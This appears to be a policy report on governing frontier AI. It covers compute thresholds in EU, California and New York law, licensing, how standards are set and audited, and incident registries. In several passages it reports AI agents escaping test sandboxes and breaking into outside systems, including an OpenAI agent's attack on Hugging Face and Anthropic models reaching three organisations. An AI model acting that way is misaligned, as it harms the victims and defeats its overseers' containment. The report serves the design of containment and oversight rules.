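Chips would give a civilian regime more leverage over military projects, which need them as much as companies do. An international register could record how many chips each state holds, whoever owns them, and so reveal a sudden transfer from companies to the defence ministry. Paragraph 14 suggests that a state could do this without exposing secrets, by reporting how many chips it has but not how it uses them. Countries that make advanced chips could require buyers to take part. The South Korean official said that an arrangement with the IAEA was effectively a precondition for obtaining submarine fuel, because the United States would not otherwise trust South Korea with the material. Such a condition would not restrain a state that controls its own chip supply, and a count would not show whether a military project's staff had tested or contained their model.

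Trager and colleagues also argue that states can try out monitoring techniques on civilian AI before using them on military systems. Inspectors could work out technical problems, such as how to confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model, and make their mistakes where less is at stake. But nobody can compel a major power's army to take part the way a regulator can compel a company. Under START I, the superpowers admitted each other's inspectors to military sites because each wanted the same access in return. A tested method would make a similar bargain easier to reach, but only if both sides wanted one.

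The alternative is to inspect all AI, including military AI, from the beginning. Trager and colleagues consider that desirable but expect it to take prolonged effort. In the meantime, a civilian regime could at least require a state to give notice when it moves a project under military authority, and to report the chips that move with it. Other members would then know that the project was no longer covered by the civilian rules, even if they could not monitor it.

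## Which models, firms and data centres the rules cover

Most civilian AI models are too weak to need a licence, so a regime needs a test that developers can use, preferably before training starts, to find out whether the rules apply. Trager and colleagues base their test mainly on computing power, because regulators can count it. In their sketch, national regulators would issue separate licences for projects, firms and data centres under IAIO standards.

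### Three licences

A developer would need a project licence to build and release any model whose training takes more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The 2023 example threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion. The developer would have to tell its regulator beforehand how it will train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks to society, and the regulator would have to be able to check that the project ran on the declared hardware. The regulator would also control access to the finished model, and could require protection against theft and unauthorised fine-tuning (further training that changes how the model behaves).

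The firm licence applies to companies that train models using more than a threshold amount of compute, which Trager and colleagues don't specify. To get it, a company has to show that its systems are secure, follow official guidance on sharing models, and document that it has complied with the rules in the past.

The data centre licence applies to sites with more than a set number of data-centre-grade chips, for example 1,000, and to the companies that operate them. An operator may not provide computing power to an unlicensed firm or project. It must account for every data-centre-grade chip it buys, protect the models on its machines from attack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. Operators who break these rules face penalties and could lose their licence.

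This last licence supports the other two, because a developer without permission would struggle to find anywhere to train. The two example figures are also fairly consistent with each other. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days, while a hundred would need more than nine months. But chips get faster, and Trager and colleagues suggest that defining a data centre by its total operations per second may work better. They also worry that a developer could split a training run across several small sites. Reports from operators would help regulators notice this, but only if some of the sites are large enough to need a licence.

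### The thresholds now in law

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, part of which appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read strictly, this could exclude an unreleased model like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

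California's law of September 2025, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward this total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model, so the law can apply well before release. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework, which must also cover the risks of using their models internally.

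New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text uses the same two figures, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. The original version was broader in some ways. According to JD Supra, it counted a company as large once it spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, and it covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026 to match California.

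Which models the rules cover depends heavily on the threshold chosen. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5 both exceed Trager and colleagues' example of 10²⁴. GPT-4 also exceeds the European threshold, but Kimi K2.5, the more capable model, falls below it. Neither reaches the American threshold.

Maldonado argues that these figures have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used 10²⁶ in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025.

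### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes C operations to train, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor f each year. After t years, a developer needs C / fᵗ operations. That number falls to a legal threshold L when C / fᵗ = L, which gives t = ln(C/L) / ln f. For a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations and a threshold of 10²⁵, C/L is 10, so t = ln 10 / ln f.

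Estimating f is difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then uses three families of Meta's openly released Llama models to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Training methods stayed the same within each family, so the differences in score showed how much extra compute helps. In the paper's central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, or about 9 based on the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

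The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures. For each level of capability, it tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a median of 16 times a year, and by about 60 times a year in an average that gave some levels more weight than others. The post compares these figures with an older estimate of 3 times a year, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

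| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Older estimate, pretraining only | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 15 months |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 13 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year for their central figure. At 50 times, the capability falls below the line in seven months, and at 1 it never does. Their result depends heavily on three families of four models each, and one family implies a rate four or five times as high as the others. MIRI's author expects about 20 times over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200, which means the capability would fall below the line in anywhere from five to about 40 months. In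 the discussion under the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant found rates of 16 to 26 times plausible for test scores but thought they overstated the underlying progress.

A regulator needs to know how little compute a follower needs to match last year's leaders. MIRI's method measures this more directly than that of Ho and colleagues, who left out distilled models. Leaving them out makes sense for studying training methods but probably overstates the compute a follower needs. However, both analyses use general tests, and the compute needed for skill at designing a pathogen may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for skill at mathematics. A planner could reasonably assume that a tenfold margin lasts about a year but should be prepared for it to last only six months.

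Lowering the training compute threshold every year would keep the old capability covered, but the burden would grow. With a sixfold reduction each year, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. A site with only a hundred of the chips assumed earlier could do that much training in four and a half months. The regime would have to lower the data centre threshold as well, and inspectors would soon be visiting universities and ordinary software companies.

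Keeping the compute threshold fixed creates a different problem, because the largest training runs keep growing. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while still missing dangerous ones.

### Compute and changes that the count misses

Training compute is a good guide to capability only if most of the capability comes from training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that reasons before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Users can also run dozens of small models together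 on one task. Caputo (2025) writes that regulators could roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the scale of its pretraining, but that this becomes harder as developers rely less on pretraining.

The data centre licence reduces this problem somewhat, because heavy use of a model also needs many chips, and operators would have to report customers who use frontier models for high-risk purposes. But an operator can't easily see what a customer's model is doing, and a moderately long calculation on a small model may not look unusual.

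Later changes to a model create another gap, because someone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it for hacking with very little compute. If the original model was below the compute threshold, the new version usually will be too. If the original was above it, California's wording seems to make the person who modified it a frontier developer, since the compute count includes the original training run. But without $500 million in revenue, that person would not need a safety framework. The project licence requires security against unauthorised fine-tuning, but that would not help once anyone can download the model.

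*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises industry recommendations for a "distillation loophole", which lets a developer leave out the compute used to train the original model when reporting the compute for a distilled one. Counting that compute would close the loophole for companies that distil their own models. This rule would be much harder to apply to a company that secretly trains on a foreign rival's outputs, because the regulator would first have to prove where the data came from.

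Even an honest developer would need detailed instructions for counting compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent on a failed run that the developer restarts, on an experimental technique that adds nothing, or on generating artificial training data. If states answered these questions differently, the same model would need a licence in one country but not in another. An international standard would at least provide one set of answers.

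### Testing for danger or regulating the developer

A regime could ignore compute and apply its rules to any model that testing shows to have dangerous capabilities. This would target what people worry about, but the test would come too late for any rule that applies before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also point out that a developer would have a reason not to investigate its models closely, since finding a danger would bring the developer under the law.

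Capability tests are more useful once a developer is already within the rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a way to be updated. The EU's rebuttal procedure fits this approach, because a model that enters the category on compute can be removed on evidence about its capability. However, a developer that wants its model removed gains from testing it badly, so someone else needs to run the tests or at least repeat them.

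Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on the developer. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. Similarly, an AI company changes its products constantly and may use one model to build or monitor others. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time, by contrast, because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

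Regulating the company covers risks that aren't features of any model, such as a spy stealing an unpublished training method or an employee sabotaging the systems that keep models contained. It also avoids arguments about when a modified model counts as a new one, since the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running. The attack on Hugging Face supports this approach, because the failures were in how OpenAI contained and monitored an agent that ran on several models. Rules that dealt with each model separately could easily have missed the problem.

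A firm might try to avoid such a rule by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that attempts would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier. This argument is convincing within one country but less so across borders, where a regulator may not be able to see a foreign parent company's accounts, and a state could lower a favoured firm's recorded spending by giving it free computing power.

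The larger problem is that small developers may become dangerous too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies might not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Open-weight models lag the frontier by only a short time, so a dangerous capability could spread soon after the first large company develops it. Their proposal is best seen as a case for relying mainly on the firm licence, but the project and data centre licences would still be needed.

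California and New York measure a developer's size by revenue, which officials can usually check from a company's accounts. But a well-funded laboratory with no products could spend billions on training without becoming a large developer under either law. A spending test, like New York's original one, would cover it. Spending is harder to compare between countries, though, because the same sum buys more engineers in some places than in others. Annual use of computing power might be a better measure for an international regime, since data centre operators could confirm it.

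### Setting the line and moving it

If the regime covers too many developers, small companies pay for risk assessments of harmless models, and regulators spend their limited time reading them. If it covers too few, a dangerous model may reach the public unchecked. Covering too few is much worse when one violation could cause a catastrophe. This favours a low threshold for coverage, but only if developers just above it have light duties.

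States could therefore attach different duties to different thresholds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) treats registration and reporting as a basic building block and licensing as one option for enforcement. An international version might require every project above 10²⁴ operations to register, which is a small burden, and reserve full licensing for the largest developers and any model with worrying test results. California already divides its duties roughly like this, though its lowest threshold is much higher.

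Someone also needs the power to change the thresholds. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the EU's figure through a delegated act, so legislators need not amend the law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 1 January 2027, but the figures stay the same until the legislature acts. The first recommendations are due fifteen months after the law's enactment, by which time the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about tenfold, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. New York's annual reports, with any recommended changes, begin a year after California's.

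The international threshold should not be written into a treaty, because a single state's slow ratification could then delay every change. States could instead agree on the threshold's purpose and let the IAIO's technical staff adjust the number within limits, though the board could still object. Without those limits, a government might push for a change that mainly burdens a rival's companies. Each home state should also be free to set a lower threshold for its own developers. Companies would have to supply much of the evidence, but they shouldn't have a vote, since each would benefit from a threshold just above its own models or just below a competitor's.

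California's law sets out three sensible criteria for any new definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether they are covered, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Compute meets the first criterion fairly well but the others less well as training methods become more complicated. Capability meets all three poorly. Company size meets all three well but is a poor guide to what a company's models can do, so it can't be the only basis for choosing which models need the closest testing.

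## Who writes the standards and how they stay current

A threshold determines which developers the rules cover, but developers also need to know what the rules require. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which proposes some precautions for AI models that can hack. They ask organisations to disconnect such models from the internet at first (air-gapping). They also want an international body to standardise ways of giving the models more access and to record containment failures. The signatories came from 34 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both 2018 Turing Award winners, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

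Someone would still have to turn this request into rules that a company can follow and an auditor can check. Suppose Norway proposes the simplest version, under which developers may test hacking-capable agents only on machines without an internet connection. The organisation that handles the proposal would largely determine how soon the rule reaches companies and whether they can ignore it.

### One rule, three routes

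Norway could take it to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which had issued over 24,500 standards across many industries by 2023, according to Trager and colleagues. ISO's voting members are national standards bodies, some of them private. Norway's is Standard Norge, whose training material describes the stages of developing a standard. The relevant committee first votes on whether to start, which normally takes 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five members must offer experts. The experts write a draft and revise it with the committee. According to an ISO handbook (2020), ISO then spends eight weeks translating the draft and sends it to all its members, who have 12 weeks to vote and comment.

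The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The limit on negative votes gives some power to countries that took no part in the drafting. If 60 national bodies vote, 16 of them can stop a draft that everyone on the committee supports. Under ISO's rules, a rejected draft goes back to the committee. An approved draft normally goes straight to publication, though the committee's leaders can add a final ballot.

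According to Standard Norge, an ISO standard takes up to 36 months to develop by the default route and as little as nine months by the shortest. ISO's planning chart starts counting only after the first vote on the proposal, and a project that keeps missing its deadlines may be cancelled. OpenAI could ignore Norway's rule even after it is published, because ISO standards are voluntary until a law or contract requires them.

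ICAO standards have more legal force. Specialist panels and the Air Navigation Commission prepare the text, governments comment, and ICAO's Council then votes. Article 90 of the Chicago Convention requires two-thirds of the Council to approve a standard. It takes effect within three months of being sent to the member states, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of them (97 of 193) register disapproval.

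A single state can still avoid the standard. Article 38 lets a government that finds full compliance impracticable notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. For an amendment, it must do so within 60 days of adoption. If AI had the same system, the United States could file a difference and let its developers continue to test connected agents. The standard would then not cover many of the companies it was written for, but other governments would know where American rules fell short and could consider this when deciding whose models to admit.

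The process usually takes about two years, and airlines may get much longer to comply. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard for tracking aircraft every 15 minutes in November 2015, but it did not apply until November 2018. National regulators then had to enforce it.

Under Article VIII of SOLAS, the shipping safety treaty, the IMO treats governments' silence as consent to most technical amendments. A proposed amendment must circulate for at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee votes, and it needs the support of two-thirds of the treaty's members present and voting. Members then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year set by the committee. The amendment is accepted unless more than a third of members object or the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It enters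 into force six months after acceptance for every member that did not object.

A quick amendment therefore takes at least two years from when the finished text is circulated, and a normal one takes three. The state where a ship is registered then has to apply the rule. Its inspectors, or private societies acting for it, survey the ship and issue a certificate that officials in foreign ports can examine.

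Governments adopted this procedure because several amendments to the previous treaty, of 1960, were never accepted by enough states to enter into force. This is a good reason to copy the IMO for AI, since a parliament that hasn't debated a containment rule shouldn't be able to delay it for everyone. But the objection rule would need careful design, because if chips replaced tonnage in the calculation, the United States might be able to block an amendment alone.

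### Keeping the text current

None of the three routes is fast enough for technical details. A tenfold margin in training compute lasts about a year, by the previous section's planning figure, but a default ISO project takes three. Hacking techniques change at least as quickly, so a list of approved sandbox software could be out of date on the day of publication. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, an interval that suits slow-changing products much better than AI agents.

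Technical staff could also update the standards within limits that states set, as suggested for compute thresholds. In Norway's case, the formal text would require developers to isolate hacking-capable agents during tests. A supplement that staff could revise every few months would specify how to confirm that a machine has no connection and which tests decide whether an agent can hack.

Letting unelected staff choose the test gives them considerable power, because that choice may determine which companies have to comply. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help check that power.

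### Who checks the checkers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for responsible forestry, separates the writing of rules from the auditing. Trager and colleagues describe the chain:

- The FSC writes the standard.
- More than forty certification bodies audit forestry companies and their projects against it.
- A single accreditation body, Assurance Services International, audits the certification bodies.

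A forestry company can choose among many certifiers, so the system can handle a lot of audits. But the company usually pays the certifier and may prefer a lenient one. The accreditation body is meant to catch certifiers that become lenient to win business.

Part of this chain already exists for AI. ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. In 2025 they added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified its management system, yet its models broke into three organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The auditor may have done its job properly, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers such things as responsibilities, risk assessment and internal review, and a company can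 do these well enough to pass even if one of its sandboxes fails to contain a model.

ICAO and the IMO both write standards and audit states against them. Their auditors can ask the drafters what an unclear sentence means, and if twenty states misread the same rule, the drafters soon hear about it. But an organisation that does both may be slow to admit that its own standard doesn't work, and a government that influences the text may also influence the audit.

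Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO both write the standards and audit states against them. This seems reasonable at the start, when the standards will need frequent correction and there are only a few states to audit. But auditing companies requires many specialists and could lead to disputes over a particular firm's certificate. It makes more sense for certifiers to audit companies and for an accreditor to oversee the certifiers, provided that the accreditor doesn't depend on AI companies for its income.

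The IEC uses another method for electrical products. Its testing bodies review one another, and participating countries are not allowed to repeat each other's tests. This prevents a government from using endless testing to keep out foreign goods. Copying this ban for frontier AI now would be a mistake, because a second laboratory may well find a capability that the first one missed.

### Procedures or outcomes

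Norway's rule prescribes a procedure, which an inspector can check without knowing much about AI. An outcome standard would instead require that an agent never reach a system outside the test, and would leave the method to the developer. It would last longer because it doesn't depend on particular equipment, and a developer could adopt a better sandbox without waiting for a committee. However, someone has to be able to tell before the test whether the sandbox will hold.

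RAND (2024), an American research institute, took a middle course on preventing the theft of model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model. It set out five security levels, each with measures meant to stop a particular class of attacker. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest is aimed at the most capable states. RAND estimated that an amateur exploiting existing flaws in the software around a model would have a less than 20 per cent chance of success, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most capable states. A regulator could require a level by name and later update the measures it includes.

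RAND intended these levels as guidelines, not as requirements that companies must prove they meet. The levels also deal mainly with attackers trying to break in, while a containment standard has to deal with an agent that may have legitimate access to the machine and can try thousands of ways to get out. The format would still be useful if security researchers could define comparable levels for containing agents.

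Another option is a safety case. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. The developer has to explain why its sandbox will contain its agent, and the regulator looks for mistakes in the argument. This can work for a new design that no existing procedure covers, but the regulator needs enough expertise to reject a bad argument from a company that knows far more about the system.

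An outcome as broad as "the model is safe" would be useless as a standard. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, said in August 2026 that few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe, and compared current AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s. The comparison is fair to a point, but early aviation authorities could require aircraft to be airworthy without first proving that flying was safe. An AI regulator can likewise start by setting requirements for the sandbox.

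For now, a fixed procedure is probably the better default, because few regulators could judge a safety case well. Developers could then get permission to use another method by showing that it works at least as well. SOLAS similarly lets a government accept different equipment on a ship if it is at least as effective, but the government must tell the IMO.

### A common minimum and stricter regions

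Many countries treat ICAO standards as a baseline and impose extra safety requirements on foreign aircraft. If AI standards worked the same way, Norway's rule could be the minimum, and the European Union could also require an independent inspection of every test site. The EU would not have to wait for the rest of the world, and other countries could learn from the results.

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that firms no longer know which AI rules to follow or which auditors to hire. They cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. An agency that writes distinctive rules adds to this confusion, but copying existing rules may entrench their faults.

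The best compromise is to standardise the measurement and let each region choose its own pass mark. If every evaluator tests hacking ability in the same way, the EU can restrict a model at a lower score than Singapore does, and the developer only has to run one set of tests. Countries can also accept each other's results more easily. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists recognition of other countries' results among the questions that a UN convention on AI would still have to settle.

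### Frontier AI standards in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed text. The Commission published it in July 2025, about ten months after drafting began. Independent experts led the work, and about a thousand participants contributed. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

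The EU's harmonised standards have been much slower. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a set for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the EU has since postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support. Little of this work concerns frontier models directly, but it shows that a law can be delayed when it depends on unfinished standards.

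Several governments have also built their own expertise through AI safety or security institutes. In November 2024 these institutes formed an international network with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its main technical output has been joint testing exercises, including one on AI agents, and it does not write binding standards.

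The institutes depend on companies and governments for access to models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reviews models under voluntary agreements, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The Trump administration had stopped US developers from giving Britain's institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. A standard that relied on the British institute's tests could have suddenly become unusable. The US government has also decided not to publish its framework for testing models' hacking abilities, Semafor reports. Other countries can't adopt the framework without seeing it, though there may be good security reasons for withholding it.

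### Building on what exists

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is also developing standards for AI agents. Biometric Update reports that the ITU's security group had 25 projects on agents, up from eight a year earlier, and that 54 governments backed a new ITU group on identity and trust. The agent projects cover topics such as how an agent proves who it works for, what records it must leave and how someone can suspend it. Countries that are often absent from AI policy also take part. Of the 42 national delegations at the security group's June meeting, 29 came from countries that borrow from the World Bank.

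An existing body like the ITU already has staff, procedures and members, while a new one might need years of negotiation before its first technical meeting. But the ITU can't decide who has to follow its standards or punish anyone who doesn't. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention in September, citing the ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. According to the news site Arab48, ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, have discussed something smaller, a technology stability board that would assess AI models.

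The quickest way to establish Norway's rule would be to draft it in an existing organisation and have a few governments write it into national law. A new institution could take over the text later. Its founders would then negotiate how to enforce a rule that already works somewhere, which is easier than negotiating every word from scratch.

### Company expertise and company influence

The companies are already writing guidance for themselves. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association set up by leading developers, published its first report on managing a specific kind of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The technical report says that firms must weigh the benefits of their models to defenders. This is sensible advice, but a firm that estimates both the benefits and the risks, and profits from the release, has an obvious reason to favour the benefits.

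Five months after the report appeared, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Guidance from companies was not enough to prevent it. A standard-setter should still consult the companies, because they know which tools their agents need and where earlier sandboxes failed. It could require them to supply evidence and let them comment in public, while independent specialists write the text and decide what goes into it. Experts who take money from developers should have to disclose it. Biometric Update reports that Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, proposes a similar rule for those who evaluate models.

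A standard-setter could find such specialists in containment among the letter's signatories, who include many university security researchers. Standards for some other tests depend on dangerous information that the drafters cannot publish. The section on checking developers without spreading their secrets covers this problem.

### What the scientists' letter would take

The air gap for tests could become a standard almost immediately because it is easy to verify. An inspector can look for cables and wireless hardware and try to contact an outside server. The rule would need to specify how staff bring in software and take out results, but operators of secure government networks have dealt with this for decades. Anthropic said a configuration error had given its models internet access during tests, and a compulsory connection check before each test might have caught it. According to Arab48,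 Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales who signed the letter, told Australia's ABC that basic measures could have prevented some of the breaches.

The proposal is harder to apply once a model goes on sale. The scientists ask organisations that deploy hacking-capable models, as well as those that test them, to begin with air-gapping. Read literally, this would take many of the best commercial models off the internet. Governments could probably agree to require air-gapping during testing long before they agreed to require it for deployment.

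They would also have to agree on which models count as "cyber-capable", a term that the scientists don't define. OpenAI rates its models against "High" and "Critical" levels of hacking ability, but other developers use their own criteria. A model's score depends on the tools it has and how many attempts it gets. Without a shared test, a company could avoid the air gap by testing its model with fewer tools or attempts.

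Measuring how well a sandbox holds is even harder. Suppose an agent has the same probability p of escaping on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no escapes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest escape rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without an escape, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. After 3,000, it could be 0.1 per cent, or about a thousand escapes in a million runs. This calculation understates the uncertainty for real agents, because they may face situations that the tests didn't include. This is why "high-assurance", the scientists' other main requirement, doesn't yet have an agreed measure for a connected model.

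An incident registry needs less precision. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case, a document arguing that the system does not threaten national security. Developers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The definition is flexible, but a company that makes few specific claims would have few incidents to report. For containment, a simpler rule would count any case in which a model reaches a system that its operators had not authorised it to access. Logs can usually show whether that happened.

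The EU code sets a longer deadline, giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of it. The difference would have mattered little in July, because OpenAI didn't learn of its agent's attack until it was over.

The registry will need a severity scale to separate a harmless stray connection from a serious attack, but nobody has agreed on one. Nuclear regulators use a seven-level scale for events at power plants. AI regulators could begin with a simpler one, based on whether an outsider lost data, money or control of a system. They should also wait to publish an incident until the victim has fixed the flaw, which is consistent with the scientists' request that incidents become public "eventually".

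The registry may be the easiest part to start politically. Walsh compares it to how the whole airline industry learns from accidents, and says that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. LeCun did not sign the letter, but his view that the incidents were engineering failures is a good reason to record them. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, told Reuters that the AI Act is already sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Even if that is true for companies that operate in Europe, European officials would benefit from hearing about an escape at a developer elsewhere. The reports would also begin to provide evidence of how often sandboxes fail in real use, which a standard for connected models lacks.

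## Auditing states or inspecting firms

If the air gap became an international standard and the United States wrote it into law, someone would still have to check whether developers keep hacking-capable agents offline during tests. An international body could send its own inspectors to OpenAI's test site, or it could examine how well an American regulator supervises OpenAI and leave the site visits to that regulator. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO examine the regulator, as ICAO, the IMO and FATF already do in their fields.

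### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO began its safety audits in 1999, after a rise in aircraft accidents. It audits the national authorities that oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control, and the bodies that investigate accidents. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors worked from a standard list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight areas, such as aircraft operations, and to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. Five of these elements cover what a regulator needs, such as laws, trained staff and technical guidance, and the other three cover its work in licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems.

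If a state can't provide enough evidence on a question, the auditors issue a finding and mark the answer "not satisfactory". The score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Questions on aircraft manufacturing, for example, don't apply to a country that builds no aircraft. Every question has the same weight, so poor training records could lower a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the questions that affect operational safety most.

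ICAO reviews some evidence at its headquarters, such as proof that a state has passed a law, but auditors have to visit to find out whether inspectors do their work. ICAO borrows many of its auditors from governments. In 2022–2024, 31 states and the EU's aviation safety agency lent it experts for short periods (ICAO, 2025). Anyone can compare states' latest scores on ICAO's public web tool, *Safety Audit Results*.

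The audit report gives a world average of 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, although the Assembly paper gives 67.71. In July 2026 ICAO put the 2025 average at 69 per cent. At the end of 2024, states scored 78.3 per cent on primary legislation, 63.1 on surveillance and only 57.1 on resolving safety problems. Over ten years, scores on the five elements that cover laws, staff and guidance had risen by an average of 9.6 points, while the score for resolving problems had risen by two.

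Some regions have a much wider gap. West and Central Africa scored 82.6 per cent on legislation, close to the 84.5 per cent for Europe and the North Atlantic, but 35.7 per cent on resolving safety problems, compared with 70.5 per cent. An audit of the laws alone would have missed this difference.

Staffing is a large part of the problem. ICAO found that 45 per cent of states did not ensure that their authorities could recruit and keep enough qualified people, partly because industry pays more. The same share had not finished setting up a comprehensive programme to check that airlines continue to follow the rules. An AI regulator would have to compete with OpenAI and Google for staff, so auditors should look closely at who works for the regulator and how long they stay.

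ICAO does not audit states at fixed intervals. It chooses them according to their earlier results, volume of air traffic and progress in correcting problems. ICAO's newsletter *Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities and seven postponements for 2025. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once.

Scores can change a lot in that time. When ICAO compared states' latest audits with their previous ones, it found that scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. Nigeria's score rose from 70.23 to 91.45 per cent after a mission in 2026, according to Omobola. Such missions check whether a state has fixed problems found earlier, so they are more likely than a full new audit to raise a score.

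Serkan Simitcioglu, the ICAO official who took over the audit programme in 2026, says there is a clear need to explore time limits for old audit results, but ICAO has not decided on any. An AI audit should have an expiry date from the start, because after two or three years it may describe tests that no developer still runs. A serious incident should also trigger an early audit.

It is hard to say how much the audits have improved safety. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since 1999, but ICAO itself also credits better technology and other safety measures. The regional figures are better evidence of a narrower point, that a state audit can detect a regulator that has good laws but does little to apply them.

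### Shipping audits and what the public sees

The IMO gives the state more control over the audit. Under the rules it adopted in December 2025 (IMO, 2025), the state must agree to the audit team's leader, members and size. The team checks the state's laws and how it enforces them, in areas such as safety at sea, pollution and crew training. It also checks how the state supervises the private societies that survey ships on its behalf. The state then has up to three years to correct the problems the team found.

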